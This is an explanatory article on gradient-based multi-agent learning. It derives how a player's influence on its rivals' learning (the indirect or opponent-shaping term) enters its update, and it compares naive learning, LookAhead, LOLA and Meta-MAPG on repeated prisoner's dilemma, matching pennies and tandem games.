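# Indirect gradients in multi-agent learning: how a player's influence on its rivals' learning enters its own update

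## Learning in repeated games and what a naive learner ignores

Multi-agent learning is the study of several decision-makers, human or artificial, who improve their strategies at the same time while each one's results depend on what the others do. They might be two firms that reset their prices every week, or two programs that play each other thousands of times and adjust after every match. Players often adjust by following a gradient, which means repeatedly making the small change in strategy that would raise their own payoff fastest. When several players do this at once, a change in one player's strategy has two effects. It alters that player's payoff against the others' current strategies, and it alters what the others learn next, which affects the player's later payoff. The part of the gradient that measures the second effect is the indirect term. Learning rules usually leave it out.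 According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the typical training method improves each agent's own behaviour without accounting for how its actions affect what others learn.

### Players, payoffs and gradient steps

The general setting is a differentiable game, which Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, define in a few lines. Each player controls a block of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and has a payoff that depends smoothly on everybody's parameters. The parameters may be the probabilities of a few moves or the many weights of a neural network. With two players, write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for the payoffs. One round of learning is then

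θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

θ₂ ← θ₂ + δ ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where δ is the size of the step. Both players compute their derivatives at the current strategies and both move at once. A player that updates in this way is a naive learner, the name that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use. What makes it naive is the derivative ∂V₁/∂θ₁, which measures how V₁ responds to θ₁ while θ₂ stays exactly where it is.

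A single learner with a small enough step climbs steadily towards a local maximum of its payoff. When two players learn at once, each one's steps keep changing the payoff surface that the other is climbing. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) attributes most of the resulting difficulty to the fact that the players' joint update is in general not the gradient of any single function. The usual guarantees of gradient ascent therefore do not apply.

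### Equilibria, resting points and basins

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Gradient learners only make small changes, so the theory mostly uses a local version, in which no player gains by making a small change alone. A resting point of a learning rule is a set of strategies at which the rule stops changing them. Naive learners rest where each player's own gradient is zero or points outside the permitted range, as when it would lower a probability that is already 0. Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point for naive learners, because a player that could still move along its gradient could raise its payoff by doing so. Some resting points are not Nash equilibria, however, because a player's gradient is also zero at a local minimum of its payoff.

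A resting point is stable if players who start slightly away from it return to it. The usual test uses the matrix of derivatives of all the players' gradients at that point. If the players use gradient ascent, the point is stable when all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. The basin of a resting point is the set of starting strategies from which learning converges to it.

Three small games show that these ideas are only loosely connected. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same face and player 2 wins if they differ. Let x and y measure how far each player leans towards heads, with 0 for an even chance. The payoffs are then xy and −xy, and the only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) shows that naive learners spiral outwards from this equilibrium for any step size δ, because each step multiplies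 their squared distance from it by 1 + δ².

If both players now receive xy, the origin is still a Nash equilibrium, since a player who moves alone still receives 0. But two naive learners who start anywhere off the line x = −y eventually move away from the origin and their payoffs keep rising, so the equilibrium's instability benefits both of them.

In the third case, naive learners settle at a stable point that is not an equilibrium of the game. Player 1 has the payoff x²/2 − 2xy and player 2 has the payoff 2xy − 3y²/2. If y stays at 0, x = 0 gives player 1 its lowest payoff, and player 1 would gain by moving in either direction. Naive learners with small steps still settle at x = y = 0, because when x drifts away, y follows it towards 2x/3, which changes the sign of player 1's own gradient and pushes x back.

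Mazumdar and colleagues show that both failures extend beyond isolated examples. General games can have stable resting points that are not Nash equilibria, as well as Nash equilibria that gradient learners avoid from almost every starting point.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case in this literature is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

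| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Each then gets −2, though both would prefer the −1 from mutual cooperation. The table can also be read in a way that is useful later. Each player starts at −2, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the other player's by b = 2.

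In a repeated game, a player can make its next move depend on what has already happened. Foerster and colleagues let the game run forever and discount the future, so that a payoff t rounds ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ = 0.96. Their players remember only the last round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe a strategy. One is for the opening move, and the other four are for the possible outcomes of the previous round, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own move. Remembering only one round is less of a restriction than it seems, because a longer memory gives a rival no advantage against a player who remembers one round. Press and Dyson proved this theorem, and both Foerster and colleagues and Letcher rely on it.

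Two strategies of this kind turn the game into a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next outcome depend only on the present one. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the chance of another round of it is the product of the two players' CC probabilities. Collect these chances in a four-by-four matrix M, the chances for the opening round in a row u, and player 1's four payoffs in a column r. Player 1's total payoff is then

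V₁ = u (I − γM)⁻¹ r

which is a smooth function of ten numbers, five for each player. Its derivatives are exact, and a naive learner in this game needs no sampling or guesswork.

The two most important strategies are always-defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, write always-defect as an opening probability of 0 followed by (0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat as an opening probability of 1 followed by (1, 0, 1, 0). Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments around 1980, but its reputation as the best strategy has not lasted. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies and found none that does well in all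 conditions.

Each strategy is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. Against always-defect, a player who cooperates loses 1 in that round and gains nothing later. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation yields −1 a round, for a total of −25 at γ = 0.96, while steady defection yields 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of −48. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is also worse than steady cooperation, since it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. Steady cooperation beats both alternatives for any γ above 1/2.

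These are not the only two. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, give the condition for a cooperative equilibrium among strategies with one round of memory when players do not discount. With the payoffs above, the CC probability must be 1, the DD probability at most 1 minus the CD probability, and the DC probability at most twice 1 minus the CD probability. The bound on DD stops a rival from profiting by always defecting, and the bound on DC stops it from profiting by defecting once and then making amends. Tit-for-tat is well within both bounds, and a continuum of more generous versions, which forgive up to half of all defections, also meets the condition.

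More generally, the folk theorem of repeated games shows that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium, because each can threaten to punish a departure from it. Taking turns to exploit each other averages −1.5, more than the −2 each can secure alone, so it can also be an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, so Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, and others use learning dynamics to address that question.

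### Reaction within play and change between updates

Tit-for-tat's five numbers stay the same however long the game lasts, but they make it respond to each of the other player's moves one round later. The naive learner's gradient includes all of that response, because V₁ is the payoff from the whole repeated game. The derivative with θ₂ held fixed therefore accounts for the effect of a change in θ₁ on every later round, including any retaliation.

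Wolfe and Plotkin study strategies defined by two numbers: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance after the other player defected. The difference r = p − q is the player's reciprocity. They show that in a long game without discounting, player 2 cooperates in a fraction q₂ + r₂x₁ of rounds if player 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁. For each extra unit of cooperation, player 1 therefore gives up c and gets back br₂. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating more raises player 1's payoff whenever r₂ is above 1/2. If r₂ is 0.8, for example, cooperating in another tenth of the rounds means giving up 0.1 per round and getting back 0.16. A naive learner will thus learn to cooperate with a fixed and sufficiently reciprocal rival, even though it has no model of how other players learn.

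The gradient leaves out any change in r₂. Player 2 is also learning, and by the same formula the direction of its update depends on player 1's reciprocity. Suppose both start with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, so each has a reciprocity of 0.3. Each player gives up 1 for a unit of extra cooperation and gets back 0.6, so each lowers both p and q. Reciprocity cannot exceed p, and p only falls, so the return stays below 1 and the pair ends up in mutual defection. The same reasoning holds for any two players who both start with p below 1/2, so all such pairs lie in the basin of mutual defection.

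Now suppose player 1 starts at p = 0.8, with a reciprocity of 0.7. Extra cooperation now returns 1.4 to player 2, who begins to learn to cooperate, and player 1 would benefit from that. But player 1's gradient still points toward a lower p, because it treats r₂ as fixed at 0.3, and a high p reduces player 1's payoff against such a rival. All the benefit of player 1's reciprocity comes from strategies that player 2 has not yet learned, which ∂V₁/∂θ₁ does not take into account.

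A rival can respond to a player's moves under a fixed strategy, or it can change its strategy as it learns, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Experimenters separate them by timing. In the set-up of Foerster and colleagues, strategies stay fixed during an episode and learning happens between episodes. The learners of McAvoy and colleagues likewise revise their strategies only after a repeated game has ended. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, distinguish the effects by the memory each requires. A player needs the history of the current episode to play a strategy like tit-for-tat, and a record across episodes to notice how its rival is learning.

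Some recent systems make it harder to tell a fixed policy that responds to its opponent from one whose weights change. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains sequence models, networks that take in the whole record of a game so far. Even with their weights frozen, these models infer what sort of opponent they face during a single game and adjust their play to it. The ordinary gradient accounts for this adaptation, as it does for tit-for-tat, because one fixed set of parameters produces all of it, though an observer might well call it learning. The gradient leaves out only changes in the weights.

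### The moving target

A naive learner picks the best small change to θ₁ against the current θ₂, but θ₂ has also changed by the time the new θ₁ is played. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call this the moving target problem and regard it as the difference between multi-agent and single-agent learning, where finding one fixed optimal strategy is enough. The target also moves partly in response to the learner's own changes. A player could predict its rival's next update and still ignore its own influence on that update, and the full gradient has separate terms for the rival's movement and the player's influence on it.

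When a player accounts for its influence on its rivals' learning, this can change whether learning converges, where it settles, and which equilibrium the players reach when the game has several. Naive learning fails to converge even in matching pennies. Letcher and colleagues point out that the indirect term need not be zero at a Nash equilibrium, so a player who adds it may move away from strategies that were already optimal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players get −1 or −2 a round depending on which equilibrium they reach, and naive learners mostly end up with −2.

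## The terms of the full gradient

To account for a rival's learning, a player must predict what the rival will learn next. The simplest prediction is that the rival will take one naive gradient step from its current strategy. Player 1 can then work out how a change in its own strategy affects the payoff it will get after that step. The gradient of this later payoff is the naive learner's gradient plus two corrections.

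### Deriving the three terms

Player 2's predicted step is

Δθ₂ = α ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where α is the look-ahead rate, the step size that player 1 assumes player 2 will use. As Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, point out, it may differ from player 2's actual step size. After the step, player 1's payoff will be V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces this by the current payoff plus the slope of V₁ in θ₂ times the step:

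V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (∂V₁/∂θ₂) Δθ₂

Now differentiate the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. The current payoff gives ∂V₁/∂θ₁. The rest is a product of two factors that both depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives two more terms:

- direct term: ∂V₁/∂θ₁
- anticipation term: (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) Δθ₂
- indirect term: (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁) (∂V₁/∂θ₂)

Substituting the formula for Δθ₂ makes the last two easier to compare:

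anticipation = α (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) (∂V₂/∂θ₂)

indirect = α (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) (∂V₁/∂θ₂)

The anticipation and indirect terms are each a mixed second derivative of one player's payoff times a first derivative of the other's. If each player has more than one parameter, the second derivatives become matrices and the first derivatives become vectors. Letcher and colleagues show that with more than two players, player 1's gradient has one direct term, plus an anticipation term and an indirect term for every rival.

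### What each factor measures

A naive learner uses only the direct term. The anticipation term corrects the direct term for the rival's new position. Δθ₂ is the step the rival is about to take, and ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is the change in player 1's gradient per unit of that step. In this term, player 1 takes the rival's step as given and accounts only for how it changes player 1's gradient.

In the indirect term, ∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁ measures how much the rival's step would change if player 1 changed its strategy, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much player 1's payoff changes per unit of change in the rival's strategy. The term is zero if player 1 cannot affect the rival's step, or if the rival's strategy makes no difference to player 1's payoff.

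The mixed second derivative appears because player 2's step is proportional to the slope of V₂ in θ₂. Player 1 can alter the step only by altering that slope, and the rate at which the slope changes with θ₁ is the derivative of V₂ taken once in θ₂ and once in θ₁.

Both corrections vanish when the prisoner's dilemma is played only once, because the mixed second derivative is zero for both players. If the players cooperate with probabilities x₁ and x₂, player 2's payoff is −2 − x₂ + 2x₁. Its slope in x₂ is −1 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cannot affect what player 2 learns. When the game is repeated, player 2's net return on an extra unit of cooperation is 2r₁ − 1, which player 1 can raise by reciprocating more. Since player 1 gains when player 2 cooperates, the indirect term pushes player 1 toward more reciprocity.

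The chain rule can also split the gradient without the Taylor expansion. Applied directly to V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), it gives two terms instead of three. The first, the slope of V₁ in θ₁ at the rival's predicted new strategy, combines the direct and anticipation terms. The second is the indirect term, with ∂V₁/∂θ₂ also measured at the new strategy. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proves a version of this split for any rival whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule. The paper calls the two parts the direct term and the shaping term, so its direct term includes the anticipation term.

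Their theorem also shows that the second derivative comes from how the rival learns. If the rival's state is its parameters and the rival updates them by following a gradient, differentiating through that update produces ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂. Sane and colleagues mainly study a different state, an observer's belief about a player's hidden role, which the observer updates during play by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule contains no gradient, so differentiating through it requires only first derivatives.

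### The terms at a single point

Much of the later literature gives each player a loss to minimize, so each player steps against the gradient of its own loss. Suppose player 1 controls x and has the loss xy, while player 2 controls y and has the loss −xy. This is matching pennies with the roles exchanged. Let x and y both start at 1, and let α be 0.1.

The slope of player 1's loss in x is y = 1, so the direct term is 1. The slope of player 2's loss in y is −x, and stepping against it raises y by αx = 0.1. This increases the slope of player 1's loss in x from 1 to 1.1, so the anticipation term is 0.1. The indirect term is also 0.1, because each unit increase in x adds 0.1 to player 2's step, and each unit increase in y raises player 1's loss by x = 1. The three terms add up to a full gradient of 1.2.

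A small change in x confirms the sum. If x stays at 1, y rises to 1.1 and player 1's loss is 1.1. If player 1 lowers x to 0.99, player 2's step shrinks to 0.099 and the loss is 0.99 × 1.099, or about 1.088. The loss is about 0.012 lower, which is 1.2 times the change in x. The direct term accounts for about 0.010 of the difference, and the other two terms for about 0.001 each.

The last two terms are equal here because the game is zero-sum. When V₂ = −V₁, the formulas for anticipation and influence both become −α (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) (∂V₁/∂θ₂). They are also equal when the players share one payoff. Testing whether a learner benefits from predicting its rival or from influencing it therefore requires a game in which the players' interests only partly conflict.

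The repeated prisoner's dilemma is such a game. In the earlier example, player 1 cooperates with probability 0.8 after cooperation, player 2 does so with probability 0.4, and both cooperate with probability 0.1 after defection. Using the average payoff per round and α = 0.1, the three terms for player 1's probability of 0.8 are about −0.08, −0.03 and +0.29. The anticipation term is negative because player 2's predicted step raises its probability of cooperating after defection more than its probability of cooperating after cooperation. This makes player 2 less reciprocal and weakens player 1's incentive to cooperate. The indirect term outweighs the other two, so a player that includes it raises the 0.8, whereas a naive learner would lower it.

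### Which rules keep which terms

The two corrections come from differentiating the product (∂V₁/∂θ₂) Δθ₂, and learning rules differ in which factor they treat as fixed. A rule that fixes Δθ₂ keeps only the anticipation term, and one that fixes ∂V₁/∂θ₂ keeps only the indirect term.

Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, introduced the first kind of rule, which Letcher and colleagues later named LookAhead. They studied games with two players and two actions each, where a player's gradient is a linear function, uβ + b, of the other's probability β. Here u is the sum of the player's payoffs on the diagonal of the table minus the sum of the other two. It is the second derivative that vanishes in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player first forecasts β by adding a multiple of the other player's gradient to it, then computes its own gradient against the forecast.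 Zhang and Lesser warn that if the forecast reaches too far ahead, the players can converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). They started from the Taylor expansion above but deliberately ignored the dependence of ∂V₁/∂θ₂ on θ₁ to focus on influencing the rival's direction of learning. The published rule therefore has the direct and indirect terms but no anticipation term, and they left the effect of including it to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored the term, partly because a later sampling-based version of LOLA already contained it and partly because they needed it for their stability results.

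The table gives player 1's gradient under each rule at the two points above. A positive number means that x falls in the first game, where players minimize a loss, and that the probability rises in the second, where they maximize a payoff.

| Rule | Terms | Gradient of the loss xy | Gradient of the prisoner's dilemma payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | direct | 1 | −0.08 |
| LookAhead | direct, anticipation | 1.1 | −0.11 |
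| LOLA, original | direct, indirect | 1.1 | +0.20 |
| LOLA, restated | all three | 1.2 | +0.17 |

Letcher and colleagues object to the timing in LOLA's objective, which treats player 2's step as a response to the strategy player 1 is choosing now. The players update simultaneously, so player 2 cannot see player 1's new strategy until the following step. On this view, LookAhead models the present step correctly, since player 2's step depends only on both players' current strategies. The objection is right about a single step, but player 1's new strategy does affect player 2's next one. The indirect term is best understood as an estimate of that delayed effect, and its accuracy depends on how much the two strategies change in the meantime.

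The name LOLA now covers both versions, sometimes within one paper. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) first gives LOLA without the anticipation term, then with all three terms when it introduces later work. A more serious confusion concerned competitive gradient descent, in which each update is the Nash equilibrium of a simplified local game. Its inventors, Schäfer and Anandkumar, stated that its first-order version was the same as LOLA, but Willi and colleagues proved that that version is the same as LookAhead and so has no indirect term.

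Willi and colleagues also distinguish the Taylor version of LOLA from exact LOLA, which differentiates the payoff after the predicted step without expanding it. The difference is of order α², where α is the look-ahead rate, so it matters only when α is large. In their experiments the two versions behaved differently only in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. At high look-ahead rates, players using exact LOLA swerved and those using Taylor LOLA crashed.

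### Several learning steps

A player may care about its rival's strategy after many updates, not only after the next one. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient for this case, called Meta-MAPG. All players play a batch of episodes with their starting strategies, take a gradient step, and repeat with the new strategies. Player 1 chooses its starting strategy θ₁(0) to maximise its total payoff over all batches after the first, so it can accept a loss in the first batch if that raises its later payoffs.

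With two players, the gradient of player 1's expected payoff after n updates is the expected value of

G₁ × [ ∇ log π(τ₀ | θ₁(0)) + Σₖ ∇ log π(τₖ | θ₁(k)) + Σₖ ∇ log π(τₖ | θ₂(k)) ]

Here G₁ is player 1's payoff in the final batch, τₖ is the record of play after k updates, and both sums run from k = 1 to n. The expression π(τ | θ) is the probability that a player with strategy θ makes the moves recorded for it in τ. Every ∇ is a derivative with respect to θ₁(0). Multiplying a payoff by the gradient of a log-probability is the usual way to compute a gradient from samples of play, because it makes moves more likely when high payoffs follow them.

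Kim and colleagues call the three parts the current-policy, own-learning and peer-learning terms. The current-policy term covers the effect of player 1's starting strategy on the opening batch, which all players then learn from. The own-learning term covers the starting strategy's effect on player 1's later strategies, and the peer-learning term covers its effect on player 2's. The peer-learning term is the many-step counterpart of the indirect term. Anticipation has no separate term because G₁ already comes from play against player 2's updated strategy.

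Player 1's own learning would contribute to the full gradient even if player 2 never learned. After one update, player 1's strategy is θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁. A unit change in the starting strategy therefore changes the later one by 1 + α ∂²V₁/∂θ₁², which involves only player 1's own payoff and parameters. For example, if a lone learner has the payoff −x²/2 and a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks x by a tenth, so a difference of 1 in its starting point becomes 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. This effect is useful for finding a starting point from which a player can learn well, but it has nothing to do with shaping a rival.

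The earlier meta-policy gradient, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues published in 2018, includes the own-learning term but not the peer-learning term. Kim and colleagues show that this omission is correct if the rivals learn independently of the player. That was true of the original experiments, where the opponent's successive versions came from training against copies of itself. When rivals learn from their games against the player, leaving out the peer-learning term can make the result worse than not optimising at all.

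For example, suppose player 1 receives xy and player 2 receives −xy, player 2 always starts at y = 1, and both take one naive step of size 0.75 before the payoff counts. If player 1 starts at x = 0, the step moves x to 0.75 and leaves y at 1, so player 1's payoff is 0.75. The full gradient leads player 1 to start at about x = 0.29 instead, which raises its payoff to about 0.81. Without the peer-learning term, the gradient is player 2's position after the step, 1 − 0.75x, where x is player 1's starting point. Player 1 therefore keeps raising its starting point until the gradient reaches zero at x = 4/3, where its payoff is also zero. Kim and colleagues observed the same kind of failure in this game with randomly chosen opponents, where the earlier rule's performance deteriorated during training.

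In other experiments from 2021, Kim and colleagues compared the rules using small neural networks. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG earned a total reward of 13.77 over a series of updates, against 6.13 for the rule without peer learning. Removing either the own-learning or the peer-learning term clearly reduced performance. The peer-learning term made little difference when two learners controlled the front and back legs of one simulated robot and shared its reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shared reward, since a teammate that learns to increase its own reward also increases the player's.

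Long horizons create a numerical problem for all such gradients. The effect of a starting strategy passes through every intermediate update, so the derivative is a product with one factor per step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that this product can explode. In the xy game with steps of 0.75, each joint update multiplies a small difference between starting points by 1.25, so the difference grows about 9-fold after 10 updates and about 70,000-fold after 50.

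### What a player must know

The direct term requires the least information. A player can compute it from its own payoff function and the rival's current strategy. If it does not know these, it can estimate the term by making small changes to its own strategy and recording its payoffs.

To compute the anticipation term, a player also needs to know the rival's next step and how that step changes the player's own gradient. Zhang and Lesser assume the player knows the rival's current strategy and either the rival's gradient or its payoff table. The player does not need to know why the rival's strategy is changing. If the strategy has been changing at a steady rate, the rival's last step is a reasonable forecast of its next one.

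The indirect term requires more than such a forecast. In the example with losses, player 1 could know that y is about to rise by 0.1 and still not know how much it would rise if x were different. Player 1 must know how player 2's gradient depends on θ₁, which normally requires knowing player 2's payoff function and parameters. It must also know player 2's step size and have reason to believe that player 2 follows a gradient. The exact version of LOLA gives each player the first and second derivatives of both payoffs. But it still treats the rival as a naive learner, so each player's prediction is wrong when both use LOLA.

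If the rival's parameters are hidden, Foerster and colleagues fit a model of the rival to its observed moves and differentiate through the model's predicted learning step. For neural networks this is only approximate, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, permuting the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's moves unchanged. The model may therefore predict the rival's current moves well but still give a biased and noisy estimate of how the rival will learn.

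To compute the own-learning term over several updates, a player must know its own learning rule, which it normally does. However, its later gradients also depend on its rivals' policies at that point. The peer-learning term requires the rivals' parameters at every step. Kim and colleagues give the player these parameters during training, and afterwards it adapts to new opponents using only its own observations and rewards.

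## When the indirect term changes the equilibrium and when it changes only convergence

The indirect term, even when computed exactly, may not affect where learning ends. In some games it is zero wherever naive learners settle, so it can change only whether and how quickly players reach those points. In most other games it is nonzero at an equilibrium, and players who include it move away from that equilibrium.

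### The terms at an equilibrium

Suppose two players are at an equilibrium inside the permitted range, so that ∂V₁/∂θ₁ and ∂V₂/∂θ₂ are both zero. Player 1's direct term is then zero. So is its anticipation term, which has ∂V₂/∂θ₂ as a factor: a rival that is not about to move gives player 1 nothing to anticipate. That leaves the indirect term,

α (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) (∂V₁/∂θ₂)

The equilibrium conditions require that no player can gain by changing its own strategy. They do not restrict either factor of the indirect term, including ∂V₁/∂θ₂, which measures how player 1's value changes when player 2 changes strategy.

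If each player has one parameter, the product is zero only if player 2's gradient does not depend on player 1's strategy or a small move by player 2 does not affect player 1's payoff. With several parameters, the first factor is a matrix and the second is a vector, and the product can also be zero because the matrix maps a nonzero vector to zero.

The indirect term changes only convergence in two classes of games. In a two-player zero-sum game V₁ = −V₂, so ∂V₁/∂θ₂ = −∂V₂/∂θ₂, which is zero because player 2 is at rest. In a common-payoff game V₁ = V₂, and the same argument applies without the minus sign. The common-payoff result holds for any number of players, but the zero-sum result can fail with three. Adding a third player who makes no choices and receives −(V₁ + V₂) turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game without changing the first two players' gradients.

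Outside these classes, the indirect term is zero at an equilibrium only by coincidence, so it usually moves the resting point. When α is small, the distance is roughly proportional to α.

### Zero-sum games: the same resting points, different stability

In the xy game, player 1 controls x and has the loss xy, and player 2 controls y and has the loss −xy. Let every player use α both as its step size and as its look-ahead rate. The anticipation and indirect terms are equal here, so let k be the number of corrections a rule includes: 0 for naive learning, 1 for LookAhead or the original LOLA, and 2 for LOLA with all three terms. Player 1's gradient is y + kαx and player 2's is −x + kαy, so one simultaneous step gives

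x ← (1 − kα²)x − αy

y ← (1 − kα²)y + αx

Squaring the updated x and y and adding the results cancels the cross terms, so each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 by (1 − kα²)² + α².

| Terms in the gradient | Squared distance is multiplied by | Value at α = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 + α² | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Direct and either correction | 1 − α² + α⁴ | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
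| All three | 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴ | 0.9704 | 0.22 |

A naive step is at right angles to the line from the players' current position to the equilibrium, so it always ends slightly further out, and repeated steps spiral outward. Each correction adds a movement of α² times the current distance straight towards the equilibrium, which turns the spiral inward if α is small enough. The players converge for α below 1 with one correction, but only for α below about 0.87 with both, because the double correction overshoots at larger α.

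The look-ahead rate also has to be large enough relative to the step size. With one correction, the players still spiral outwards if the look-ahead rate is less than half the step size.

LOLA had one of its first successes in matching pennies. Foerster and colleagues used the repeated game, with γ = 0.9 and strategies that remember one round. Its only equilibrium is for both players to play heads half the time, whatever happened before. With exact gradients, they reported equilibrium play at a rate of 98.8% for pairs of LOLA learners and 0% for pairs of naive learners. The naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies that a rival could easily exploit. When the players estimated their gradients from samples of play, the rates were 93.2% for LOLA learners and 13.2% for naive learners.

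In a two-player zero-sum game, the original LOLA has the same gradient as LookAhead, which ignores a player's influence on its rival. Foerster and colleagues would therefore have gotten the same result if they had used LookAhead with the same rates. They suggested that LOLA learners stay at the equilibrium because they foresee that exploiting a rival's mistake would make them exploitable at the rival's next step, but the algebra does not support a special role for influence.

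In 2018, Letcher ran both rules on this game, using LOLA with all three terms. Over 300 runs, LOLA reached the equilibrium every time, LookAhead did so in 96.1% of runs, and naive learning never did. In zero-sum games, three-term LOLA is identical to LookAhead with twice the look-ahead rate, so the experiment compared a larger and a smaller correction of the same kind, although Letcher read the gap between them as a possible advantage of shaping. He also proved that in these games three-term LOLA coincides with symplectic gradient adjustment, a rule whose only purpose is to counteract rotation.

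Although LOLA converged to the equilibrium, it finished near the middle of a tournament on the same game against older learning algorithms. Two LOLA learners also cannot gain as a pair, because their payoffs always add up to zero. Lee and colleagues trained their learned update rule on matching pennies in 2026 and, in self-play, rewarded it with the two players' average payoff. That average is always zero, so the self-play games provided no learning signal.

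The corrections cannot create or remove a resting point in a two-player zero-sum game. Letcher's formulas imply that the players' full gradients are the direct gradients multiplied by a matrix that is invertible for every α, so they are zero exactly where the direct gradients are zero. The indirect term therefore also keeps bad resting points. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) noted in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that LOLA can still settle at a point of a zero-sum game that is not a Nash equilibrium.

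In a zero-sum version of an earlier example, player 1's payoff is x²/2 − 2xy + 3y²/2 and player 2's is the negative of it. As in the earlier game, naive learners with small steps converge to x = y = 0, although player 1 would gain by moving in either direction. The point is stable if the determinant and trace are both positive. When both players add the other two terms, the determinant rises from 1 to 1 + 16α² and the trace from 2 to 2 + 16α, so the point remains stable and the indirect term doesn't help the learners escape it in this game.

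### Common-payoff games

When the players share one payoff, three-term LOLA is again LookAhead with twice the look-ahead rate. If both receive xy, for example, the origin is an equilibrium. Naive learners on the line x = y move away from it, to their mutual benefit, and their distance from it grows by 10% a step at α = 0.1. The growth is 11% under LookAhead and 12% under three-term LOLA. The origin is a resting point under all three rules, and the players move away from it in the same direction but at different speeds.

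Letcher proved that, for small enough α, LOLA converges locally, meaning from starting points close enough to the resting point, in two-player zero-sum games and in common-payoff games with any number of players. The theorem covers resting points where the matrix of second derivatives is invertible and where the gradients after a small displacement never push the players further in the same direction. No such theorem is possible for LOLA in general games, because LOLA may move the resting point itself.

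### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues built a simple game to show the damage this can do. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. Their losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term is small when one rider yields to the other, but each rider prefers to pedal forwards. Both direct gradients are 2(x + y) − 2, so every pair of forces with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium. The two losses sum to zero at each of these points, and naive learners with small steps converge to one of them.

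Now add the corrections, writing s for x + y. Player 1 predicts that player 2 will change y by −2α(s − 1). Each extra unit of x therefore lowers the predicted y by 2α, and each unit of y raises player 1's loss by 2s. The three terms of player 1's gradient are

- direct: 2(s − 1)
- anticipation: −4α(s − 1)
- indirect: −4αs

At s = 1 the first two are zero and the third is −4α. The players step against their gradients, so both push harder. They stop where the three terms add up to zero, at

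s = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

which is 4/3 when α = 0.1. The players' mean loss is s² − s, so it rises from 0 to 4/9. Letcher and colleagues ran 300 simulations from random starting points with this α and found the same average.

The displacement occurs whichever version of LOLA the players use, but its size depends on the version. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) derived the resting point for exact LOLA, which omits the Taylor expansion.

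| Rule used by both players | x + y at rest | Value at α = 0.1 | Mean loss at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning or LookAhead | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, original | 1/(1 − 2α) | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| LOLA, exact | (1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)² | 1.31 | 0.41 |
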